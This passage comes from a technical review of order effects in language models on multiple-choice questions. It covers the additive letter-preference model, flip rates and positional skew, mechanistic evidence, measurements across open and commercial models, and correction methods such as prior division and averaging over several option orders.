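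If the content favours X by 19 to 1 (95%), the same preference doubles the odds to 38 to 1 or halves them to 9.5 to 1, depending on the option order. The model chooses X both times, with 97% or 90% confidence. The table shows two more cases.

| Confidence in X from content alone | With X at A | With X at B | Does the choice flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 43% | Yes |
| 80% | 89% | 67% | No |
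| 95% | 97% | 90% | No |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% | No |

The same bias therefore matters most where the model is unsure. With two options, the choice flips when the difference in content is smaller than the difference in letter preference:

$$|c(X) - c(Y)| < |b(A) - b(B)|$$

With a 2 to 1 preference, the answer flips whenever the content gives the better option less than 67%. Confidence can also change a good deal when the answer stays the same. In the 80% case, the model chooses X under both orders, but a system with a 75% confidence threshold would accept the answer under one order and abstain under the other. Counting changed answers therefore understates how much order affects confidence.

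### Uncertain questions flip more often

The broadest test of this prediction comes from Ok, Park and Lee (2026) in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They tested 41 open models on up to 12 benchmarks, rotating each question's options until every option had appeared once under every letter. They classed a question as flipping if the model's chosen option changed between rotations, and as stable otherwise. For each question, they also recorded the gap between the two highest letter probabilities in the original order.

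Flipping questions tended to have smaller gaps. In the median pairing of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time (AUC 0.85). The entropy of the letter probabilities distinguished flipping from stable questions equally well.

Accuracy might explain this result, because easy questions tend to have both large gaps and stable right answers. Ok and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly under every order. The model always gave the same wrong answer to some of these questions and switched between wrong answers on others. The gap still separated the two groups, with a median AUC of 0.76. Because they had measured the gap in the original order, they ran a further check that excluded that order when deciding which questions flipped. The AUC was then 0.82.

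In the additive model, a gap measured under a single order already includes the letter preference, which may be one reason the gap is an imperfect guide. In the 60% example above, the gap is 50 points with X at A and 14 with X at B, although the content is the same. A question can look safe because the favoured letter happens to label the leading answer.

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied how uncertain the answer was. They gave five models 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, first with the passage that contained the answer and then without it. In a third version, both answers were irrelevant to the question and the researchers arbitrarily treated one as right. In a separate test, the models chose which of two Reddit replies had changed the original poster's mind.

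The table shows accuracy with the right answer first minus accuracy with it second, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured the first option.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers | Persuasive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | −48.7 |
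| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | −64.2 |

In all five models, the effect of order grew with each column from the first to the third, whichever option the model favoured. Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential, but the data can't establish a curve because there are only three levels of uncertainty, with no numerical measure of it. The figures for irrelevant answers are also rough, because Llama and Gemini 2 gave invalid replies to nearly a quarter of those questions.

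Very high accuracy can also hide the bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tested four commercial models and could detect a position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The upper limit fits the additive model, since a letter preference has little effect on the choice when a language model strongly favors the right answer, but the additive model does not predict the lower limit.

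None of this proves that uncertainty causes flips. Ok and colleagues measured an association and leave the question of cause open. Some other property of a question, such as unfamiliar wording, could both bring the options closer together and strengthen the letter preference. Labruna and colleagues' experiment is closer to a causal test because they changed the questions deliberately. But removing the passage also made the prompt much shorter, and the instruction changed too, so uncertainty was not the only difference.

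### What happens inside the model

Language models process a prompt through attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens. In most models attention is causal, meaning that a token can't draw on later tokens. The model therefore processes option A without information about B, C and D, but processes D with information about all the others. It computes the letter probabilities at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole list but can't change what the model has already computed for A.

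In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) showed how much this restriction can affect accuracy, though they moved a reading passage rather than the options. Across 21 models, accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options and 54.5% when it came after. With the passage last, the models were barely more accurate than with no passage.

The results don't support two other explanations. If the models were unused to seeing the passage last, post-training or worked examples should have changed the gap, but it was nearly the same in base and post-trained models, and five examples recovered only about 3 points. The models also hadn't forgotten the options, since they could repeat them accurately.

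Among models whose tokens can draw on later ones, the gap was only 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 family and almost zero for BERT and its relatives. These models also differ in size and training, so Ok and Lee's interventions are better evidence. When they blocked the options from drawing on a passage that came first, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last, replacing the model's internal states for the options with those from the passage-first prompt raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5%. Simply repeating the options after the passage raised it to 62.8%.

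The experiments show that causal attention makes the order of a prompt matter, but they don't explain why a particular model favours A or D. Placing the passage last led to a drop of 22.4 points when the right answer was at A, but only 9.9 when it was at D. Ok and Lee attribute this difference to D being nearer the passage. Causal attention alone can't produce it, because none of the four options can attend to a passage that comes after them.

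Other researchers have looked for the components that link an option's content to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. These are attention heads, components that move information between tokens, and they connect the last token of the prompt to the label of the right option. They seem to identify that label partly by its position in the list and partly by the letter itself. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that this account does not fully hold for labels other than A to D. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a different group of heads, which use the text of the options instead of their labels.

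Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs that Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B first choose a position in the option list and later attach a letter to it. They trained probes on the models' internal states. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the winning answer's position. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, that probe still worked, while a probe for the winning letter worked only close to the point where the model gives its answer.

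If so, the model could favor a position when it chooses an option or favor a letter when it labels that option, and either preference would produce an order effect. This would help explain why some experiments find evidence of position bias and others of letter bias, but Wong and colleagues did not test for position bias. Their interventions on the probes' signal for the winner changed the answer only when applied at the last token before the letter, so the experiment does not show that the earlier signal, though readable, controls the choice.

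The studies of model internals used small models or an old one. Ok and Lee's 21 models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues' two had 3 and 8 billion. Zheng, Wei and their colleagues, who directly compared the effects of an option's letter and its place, used models from 2023. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that order effects are generally smaller in larger models and when models use reasoning, so these mechanisms may have less influence on the answers of the best current models.

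### Where the additive model fails

As a first approximation, a model's letter preference can reasonably be treated as the same for all questions. Ok and colleagues estimated this preference for each model and benchmark from 5% of the questions, then compared it with the answers to the flipping questions among the rest. On benchmarks with four options, those answers leaned towards the letters the model was estimated to prefer, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Shuffling the letters in the estimate reduced the median to −0.10.

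If the approximation were exact, removing the shared preference would stop every flip. When Ok and colleagues used Zheng and colleagues' method to remove it, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping but 2.7% started. They could not determine how much of the remaining flipping came from errors in the estimate and how much from preferences that differ between questions.

Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that option order affects some questions more than others. Removing a preference shared across questions mostly changed low-confidence answers, as follows from the additive model. Averaging the probabilities over several actual orders also changed some high-confidence answers, so order affected those questions more than the shared preference predicted.

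The preferred position can reverse when the task or wording changes. All five models in Labruna and colleagues' study favoured the second of two persuasive replies, though Llama and Gemini 1.5 had favoured the first option in every version of the reading questions. The researchers suggest this may be because the stronger reply in online arguments often comes later, as a rebuttal. Phi-4 favoured the second option when the passage was missing and the first when both answers were irrelevant. In Imperatrice and colleagues' framing test, moving the risky option first lowered its probability under gain wording and raised it under loss wording.

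Worked examples in the prompt can also make a model favor certain letters. Li and colleagues put every right answer at the same letter, repeated this for each of the four letters, and compared accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 points without examples and 56.9 points with five. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, the gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. One possible reason is that the right answers in the examples fall on some letters more often than others.

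Giving each question its own letter preference can rescue the additive model, but with two options the model then fits any possible result. The two orders yield two log-odds, and the model has two free quantities to fit them, the difference in content and the difference in letter preference. With four options, the four rotations yield twelve independent log-odds and the model has only six free quantities, so the data can contradict it.

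The additive model seems to fit poorly in a four-option example from Ok and colleagues. They asked Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A under all four rotations, so it was right only when heat was option A. The table shows the probabilities in the other three rotations.

| Option at A | Place of "heat" | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
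|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The two probabilities in each row add up to 1, so the remaining options had almost none. "Electrical" beat "heat" by 0.56 to 0.44 when they were at A and B, but it had at most about 0.01 against 0.44 when they were at B and C. If the bias toward B and C is equal, the additive account requires a bias toward A over B of more than 50 to 1. If that bias applied to every question, it would override the content whenever the content alone gave the answer at B less than a 98% chance against the answer at A. More plausibly, the bias is extreme on this question in particular, or the options affect one another's scores.

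Evidence from inside the model makes such interactions likely. Wong and colleagues found that a model's internal state at an option's letter differed according to whether the previous option was correct. The state at the first option's letter also looked unlike the others, perhaps because the model has nothing to compare that option with yet. If an option's score depends on the options before it, adding its content score to its letter preference cannot capture that dependence. Wong and colleagues did not measure order effects, so it is unknown how much these differences in internal state change the letter probabilities.

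## How often option order changes answers, and in which models

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported the first widely noticed figures on option order in August 2023, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions and found that reordering the options produced accuracy gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points.

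That range is the gap between the model's highest and lowest accuracy when the researchers used the right answers to look for the option orders that helped and hurt it most. InstructGPT got 33% of the abstract algebra questions right in their original order, 72% in the most favorable orders and 2% in the least favorable. Shuffling the options without knowing the answers won't shift accuracy that much, because some questions gain from the shuffle while others lose.

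A model that ignores the question and always answers A scores about 25% under every random shuffle of four options, so its accuracy barely changes between two shuffles. But the gap between its best and worst orders is 100 points, because the best order puts every right answer at A and the worst puts none there. The gap is closer to a count of the questions whose result depends on the order than to a change in the score.

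### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues measure the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose chosen option changes between rotations of the option order. Computing it requires no answer key.

The table shows the four rotations of a question about Australia's capital, with two models that behave in opposite ways.

| Options at A, B, C, D | Letter chosen by a model that always picks Canberra | Option chosen by a model that always answers A |
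|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | A | Canberra |
| Perth, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | B | Perth |
| Melbourne, Perth, Canberra, Sydney | C | Melbourne |
| Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Canberra | D | Sydney |

The first model picks the same city every time, so its answer appears once under each letter. A consistent wrong answer, such as Sydney, would be spread the same way, so stable answers don't add to any imbalance between the letters. The question counts as a flip for the second model because it picks A all four times, choosing a different city each time.

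Only flipping questions can make the letters uneven. Positional skew measures how unevenly their answers fall, as the standard deviation of the letters' shares among them. If $F$ is the flip rate, $K$ the number of options and $g(r)$ the share of the flipping questions' answers at letter $r$, then the share of all answers at that letter is

$$f(r) = (1 - F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r)$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives $f(r) - 1/K = F\,(g(r) - 1/K)$. Every letter's deviation from an even share shrinks by the same factor $F$, so the standard deviation over the letters does too:

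$$\text{std}(f) = F \cdot \text{std}(g)$$

Ok and colleagues show that the overall spread of letter choices equals the flip rate times the positional skew. This identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds regardless of why a model flips.

A single bias score can hide how often option order changes a model's answers. Suppose two models both answer A 27% of the time, D 23%, and B and C 25% each. The first model's answer changes with the order on 40% of questions, and on those it favours A only slightly (30% against 20% for D). The second model's answer changes on only 10% of questions, but on those it heavily favours A (45% against 5%). The overall spread is identical, yet order affects the first model's answers four times as often. Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-72B on two-option questions about everyday physical tasks and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B on logic questions.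 Their spreads were nearly the same, but one changed its answers more often with a weaker skew, and the other less often with a stronger skew.

The identity holds only if every option appears equally often at every letter. With four random orders per question, the measured spread typically differed from the product by about a sixth. Testing only rotations also misses some flips. In the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues ran under all 24 orders of four options, the flip rate averaged 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orders.

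### Order effects in open models

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. They counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

More accurate models flipped less. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. Some of this is unavoidable, because every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations. If $A$ is the accuracy averaged over the rotations,

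$$F \le K(1 - A)$$

so a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the limit has no force on four-option benchmarks when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation there was still −0.88. It also stayed at −0.94 when the researchers measured accuracy and flips on different questions. As the additive model would predict, questions flip mostly where a model is unsure, and a more accurate model is unsure less often.

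Positional skew correlated much less strongly with accuracy (−0.33). More accurate models change their answers less often, but when they do, they may still strongly favor certain letters.

On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy averaged 16.7 points higher when the right answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. Changing the rotation could reverse the ranking of 15.4% of the pairs of models on a benchmark. The flip rate between two rotations is at least as large as the difference in accuracy, so a large difference means that many answers changed, though answers can also change while accuracy stays steady.

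### Asking the same question twice

Commercial models can answer an identical prompt differently from one request to the next, which makes order effects harder to identify. In the opening example of *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens is smarter. The model chose whichever child came first. It may have favored the first option, but a model that picked a child at random would also change its answer between two requests half the time.

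Telling these explanations apart requires a repeat control: asking each question again with the options in the same order and counting how many answers change. Ok and colleagues ran this control on three OpenAI models with 535 MMLU questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the chosen option changed.

| Model | Any change over four rotations (flip rate) | Two requests, same order | Two requests, different orders |
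|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2 | 16.8 | 21.0 |

The last two columns give the fair comparison, because the flip rate covers four requests and a repeat covers only two. If a model chooses between two options with equal probability, two requests disagree half the time, but four requests disagree at least once in seven cases out of eight. Comparing Terra's flip rate of 11.6% with its repeat rate of 6.2% would therefore suggest an order effect even if there were none. In the last two columns, reordering changed the answers of Sol and Terra about as often as repetition did. Luna's difference, about 4 points, was the only one too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

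Researchers don't need this control when they read the letter probabilities directly from an open model, since the same prompt should give the same probabilities each time. It is essential when a provider hides the probabilities and researchers estimate them by counting letters over repeated requests.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the largest study of current models that compares varying the option order with repeating the same order. The study tested six language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two versions of Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities over a list. Each model answered 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions, with 4 to 32 options each, eight times in the original order and eight times with the order varied. Varying the order raised the share of questions on which a model chose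 more than one answer by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points for the language models and by about 26 points for Jev.

The next table covers only the questions that a model answered correctly on the first request. It shows the percentage of these that the model got wrong at least once in the other seven requests.

| Model | Same order | Order varied |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2 | 27.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
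| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1 | 48.0 |

GLM would have lost most of the answers it lost even without reordering, whereas most of Jev's losses came with the reordering, so without the middle column GLM would look far more sensitive to order than Jev. The stronger language models lost fewer answers. Of the 487 questions that every model got right at first, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.4% correctly in all eight orders, Gemini 97.7% and Claude 96.1%.

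Each option kept its label when it moved, so the experiment could not detect a preference for a particular label regardless of its position. The language models also reasoned briefly before answering. Reshuffling the options in a lettered list might have a larger effect when the letters stay in alphabetical order and the model answers immediately.

Song and colleagues also tested twelve open imitations of Jev, all of which always return the option with the highest probability. These systems agreed with their own earlier answers on 92–100% of questions when the option order stayed fixed, but reordering the options made them lose 23–64% of their initially correct answers. Of the systems in the study, they are the closest to one that reads letter probabilities, and their results show that getting the same confidence from the same prompt every time does not protect against order effects.

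Some studies assess order effects without the control. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law school admission questions once changed the results on 0.5–6.2% of questions for frontier models and 25–30% for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, and the paper concludes that the changes were random and unrelated to position. But a preference for certain letters would also produce equal gains and losses if correct answers were spread evenly over the letters, because a shuffle would move as many of them toward a favored letter as away from it. The paper also found that the models chose all five letters about equally often, which is better evidence for its conclusion but doesn't rule out preferences for different letters on different questions.

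### Why very accurate models look unbiased

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. When Song and colleagues reversed the option order, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answers to 170 of 1,700 questions. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched between wrong options on 52 questions, so its score rose by only six questions. Some of those answers would also have changed if the questions had been repeated in the same order.

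A related weakness of counting letters helps explain why *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) could detect a position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The study gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order. It used 24,000 requests, or about 50 questions per subject and model if the requests were evenly divided.

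A model's accuracy limits how often it can choose A. Across all option orders, the right answer is at A in 25% of requests. If a model is 98% accurate and all its wrong answers are A, it chooses A in 27% of requests, the 25% where A is right plus the 2% it gets wrong. That is too close to an even share to distinguish from chance with 50 questions. At 80% accuracy, A's share could reach 45%. Tamba therefore treats the lack of a signal in the best models on ordinary MMLU questions as a failure to measure bias, not as evidence that they have none. The same preference could matter on harder questions.

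The lower limit may not apply to other models. In Ok and colleagues' larger collection, the spread of letter choices tended to grow as accuracy fell.

### Model size, reasoning and language

Putting every right answer under the same letter avoids part of this problem because it measures the bias through changes in accuracy. Li and colleagues did this for all of MMLU and for a sample of its questions in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. They recorded only the chosen answers. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters, in percentage points. In the last two columns, the models had to think step by step before answering.

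| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Average of the other four languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected. This is true when the smallest model is compared with the rest, but among the rest, the gap in the first column does not shrink steadily with size. Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a wider gap than its predecessor. Direct answers are the relevant case for letter probabilities because most systems read those probabilities without any reasoning first.

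Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in five of the seven models. GPT-5.2's gap did not change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's widened slightly from a low level. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy depended less on the letter in thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning. The paper calls thinking models nearly immune to position bias, but its multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias.

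English results also transfer poorly to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. A designer serving users in Arabic therefore can't rely on a test for order effects in English.

Reasoning may also replace instability caused by option order with variation between identical requests. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which reasoned briefly in Song and colleagues' experiment, gave more than one answer on 46.3% of questions over eight identical requests and on 51.1% when the order varied. If each line of reasoning can lead to a different answer, a confidence estimate taken after only one may be unstable even when order has little effect.

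### Very long lists

Most tests use four to ten options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 160 candidates, each with exactly one right answer. On a medical diagnosis task, they also tested GPT-5.4 and extended the lists to 640 candidates. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

Some of this decline would happen in any order, because more wrong candidates mean more chances for error. But the models also chose disproportionately from the top of the list. With 160 diagnoses, Llama 3.1 8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the right answers were spread evenly. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering so that the first candidate had the highest number, which rules out a preference for low numbers and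 suggests that position was the cause.

Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved only the right one. When the right candidate was further down the list, the model gave it a lower probability and switched to it less often from the wrong candidate it had preferred before. Prompt length seems to have a smaller effect. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at finding relevant passages, though it lowered accuracy on the diagnoses by 8.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did not remove the decline or the preference for early candidates.

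Order effects can be strong on much shorter lists. In Song and colleagues' legal questions, Jev changed its answer on about 21% of questions with four options and about 70% of those with 32. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answer on 87% of the longest lists, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 98%. Each list length had different questions, so length may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, these figures are a reason for caution about using lists of 15 to 20 options, which Kissling and colleagues' calibration results seemed to favor.

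### Written answers

The option letter with the highest probability as a model's first token can differ from the option the model chooses in its written answer. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which were told to reply with a single letter. Gemma 7B often began by repeating the word "Answer" instead. The last two columns give the entropy of the chosen options under reordering, which is 0 if the model always chose the same option and 2 if it spread its choices evenly over all four.

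| Model | First token and written answer disagree | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were steadier than answers read from letter probabilities in three of the models, but only where the first token was a poor guide to the written answer. They were no steadier in Mistral, which usually began with the answer letter as instructed. Much of the apparent instability in the other three therefore came from reading letter probabilities when the model was about to write something other than a letter. Checking the letters' total probability would help catch this error.

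The written answers still changed with the order in all four models. They also don't include a confidence estimate, so a system that uses them has to collect several answers and measure how often they agree. The comparison is old, and newer assistants follow format instructions more reliably.

### From changed answers to changed confidence

Almost all the figures so far describe which option a model chose. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, Tamba, Song and Li and their colleagues, and the LSAT study recorded the choice itself. Ok and colleagues and Wang and colleagues read letter probabilities but used them to determine the choice. Counting changed answers understates the effect on confidence, because reordering can move confidence across a threshold without changing the answer. None of these studies reports how far reordering moves the letter probabilities of a current commercial assistant.

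Lin and colleagues measured probabilities, but mainly in small open models. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) provides clearer evidence because it includes both a repeat control and a probability for each answer. Jev compared pairs of statements in replications of political science studies. When the researchers sent 493 identical requests a second time, the same statement won 98.6% of the time, and its probability moved by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Swapping the two statements changed the winner far more often, in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another.

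Jev favored the second statement by an average of 3.6 points in the first study, but had almost no average preference for either position (0.3 points) in the second. About one pair in twelve still changed its winner in the second study when the order changed. These flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the average alone would have hidden them.

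## Correcting for option order

Asking a model to ignore the order does not work. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, its accuracy on MMLU varied slightly more with the letter of the right answer (the standard deviation rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points). Adjusting the letter probabilities works better. Prior correction estimates how strongly the model favours each letter and divides that preference out. Order averaging asks the same question with the options in several orders and combines each option's probabilities, so that the letter preference cancels out.

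### Dividing out the letter prior

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, relies on the additive model, in which an option's log score is the sum of a content score and a letter preference. The letter prior is that preference written as probabilities that sum to 1. The method has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one under every rotation of its $n$ options.
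2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations and convert the averages back to probabilities.
3. Average the results over the sampled questions to get the letter prior.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

If $p_r(\ell)$ is the probability of letter $\ell$ under rotation $r$, the estimate from one sampled question is

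$$\hat{P}(\ell) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \log p_r(\ell)\right)$$

and the corrected confidence in an option $o$ at letter $\ell$ is proportional to $p(\ell)/\hat{P}(\ell)$, with $\hat{P}$ now averaged over the sample. The estimate works because each option has each letter exactly once over the rotations. The content therefore adds the same amount to every letter's average, and only a letter preference can make the averages differ. Nobody needs to know the right answers.

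In the earlier two-option example, X has a 60% probability based on content alone, and the letter A doubles an option's odds. X therefore gets 75% when labeled A and 43% when labeled B. Across the two orders, letter A gets 0.75 and 0.57, and letter B gets 0.25 and 0.43. The geometric means are 0.65 and 0.33, which normalize to a prior of two thirds for A and one third for B. Dividing each order's probabilities by this prior and renormalizing gives X 60% in both orders.

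This result is exact because the prior came from the question itself. For most questions, PriDe uses an average prior from other questions. Suppose the model has no letter preference on one of these questions and gives X 60% in either order. Dividing by the same prior would give X 43% when it is listed as A and 75% when it is listed as B, an order effect as large as the one removed from the first question. This is one way the correction can make an answer change with option order when it didn't before.

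Zheng and colleagues found that samples of 2% and 20% gave similar priors, and that a prior from one subject worked reasonably well on others. Accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different, so they recommend estimating the prior again when the questions change. In sampled lists, removing duplicates leaves some questions with four options and others with two or three. A prior over four letters does not fit a shorter list, so a designer would need a separate prior for each list length.

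The method also needs the probability of each option letter. GPT-3.5 did not return these probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers per prompt. A letter with a true probability of 1% will be missing from more than a third of such sets of 100, which makes its estimated probability zero and its logarithm undefined.

Batch calibration is a simpler form of prior correction. Ok and colleagues tested a variant that uses the ordinary average of each letter's probability over the sampled questions and their rotations as the prior. In the 60% example, this gives a preference for A over B of 1.95 to 1, close to the true 2 to 1. But if content alone gives X 95%, the estimate is only 1.15 to 1, because the same preference changes probabilities near 0 or 1 only slightly. A prior estimated from mostly easy questions should therefore understate the preference that matters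 on hard ones.

Wei and colleagues instead divide by the share of about 200 validation questions on which the model chose each letter. If the options appear in only one order, this share reflects both the model's letter preference and the positions of the right answers. For example, if a third of the right answers are at C, a perfect model chooses C a third of the time, and the correction penalises those correct choices. Sampled lists could have this problem if the system lists candidates in the order it first drew them, because the model's most frequent answers tend to be drawn early.

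With GPT-3.5, the count-based correction raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points on four of six benchmarks, by 4.3 points on WinoGrande, and by 9.6 points on MathQA, a set of five-option mathematics problems. On MathQA, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 22.4%, only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

### Asking under several orders

Order averaging doesn't require estimating the preference, but it requires more calls to the model. The most thorough version uses all $n!$ orders. Using only the $n$ rotations still gives every option every letter once. Wei and colleagues use only an order and its reverse. The table shows the average number of calls per question.

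| Method | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction with a 5% sample | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2 |
| All rotations | 4 | 5 |
| All orders | 24 | 120 |

If $p_r(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ under the $r$-th of $m$ orders, the arithmetic and geometric means are

$$\bar{p}(o) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} p_r(o), \qquad \tilde{p}(o) \propto \left(\prod_{r=1}^{m} p_r(o)\right)^{1/m}$$

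Wei and colleagues multiply each option's two probabilities and choose the option with the largest product, without taking the root. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product. The next table applies all three rules to the two-option example, with the products rescaled to sum to 1. The preference again doubles the odds of the option at A.

| Confidence from content alone | Under the two orders | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product without the root |
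|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% and 43% | 59% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 89% and 67% | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| 95% | 97% and 90% | 94% | 95% | 99.7% |

The geometric mean exactly recovers the probabilities based on the options' content, because each option benefits from the preference once and the effect cancels. The arithmetic mean comes close. The product picks the same answer as the geometric mean, which is all Wei and colleagues used it for. But it squares the odds, treating the two orders as independent evidence even though both probabilities come from the same model reading the same options. An answer that should get 80% would get about 94%, so a system with a 90% threshold would wrongly accept it.

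The geometric mean is exact only if the additive model holds, and one extreme probability can dominate it. Suppose Canberra gets 0.90 under three orders and 0.001 under the fourth, with Sydney getting the rest each time. The arithmetic mean gives Canberra 68%, but the geometric mean gives it 48%, which makes Sydney the top answer.

The choice of rule seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* compared the two means and a majority vote over four rotations, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 1,200 benchmark questions each. The differences in accuracy were too small to rank the rules. The geometric mean's answers changed least when the researchers repeated the procedure with a different set of rotations.

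Most of the gain came from adding a second order. In the uncompressed models, averaging two orders raised accuracy by 3.5 and 3.2 points over a single order, and averaging four raised it by 5.3 and 3.8.

Even four rotations leave some dependence on order. The researchers compared the answer from the four rotations of a list with the answer from the four rotations of the same list reversed. The two differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. Rotation cancels any fixed letter preference, but an option usually keeps the same neighbour in front of it, so effects of the options on one another can remain. Only an average over all orders is certain to stay the same however the options are rearranged.

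The option "none of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list. Always keeping it last avoids this, but then rotation cannot cancel the model's bias toward or against the last letter. A wording such as "none of the listed answers" can move with the other options.

There are ways to make the extra calls cheaper. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, process the question once and reuse that computation for every order. With $k$ orders, $Q$ tokens before the options and $O$ tokens in the options, this saves

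$$\frac{(k-1)\,Q}{k\,(Q+O)}$$

of the tokens. The saving was 36–55% on their benchmarks. It would be much smaller for a short question with long sampled answers. A question of 20 tokens followed by 200 tokens of options would save only 7% over four orders.

On a local machine, compressing a model can offset the extra work of running each question in a second option order. In *Bits or permutations?*, storing each weight in 6 bits instead of 16 did not reduce either model's accuracy. Running the 6-bit model twice, once per option order, required reading 78% as much weight data as running the uncompressed model once, and raised accuracy by 4.1 points for one model and 3.2 for the other.

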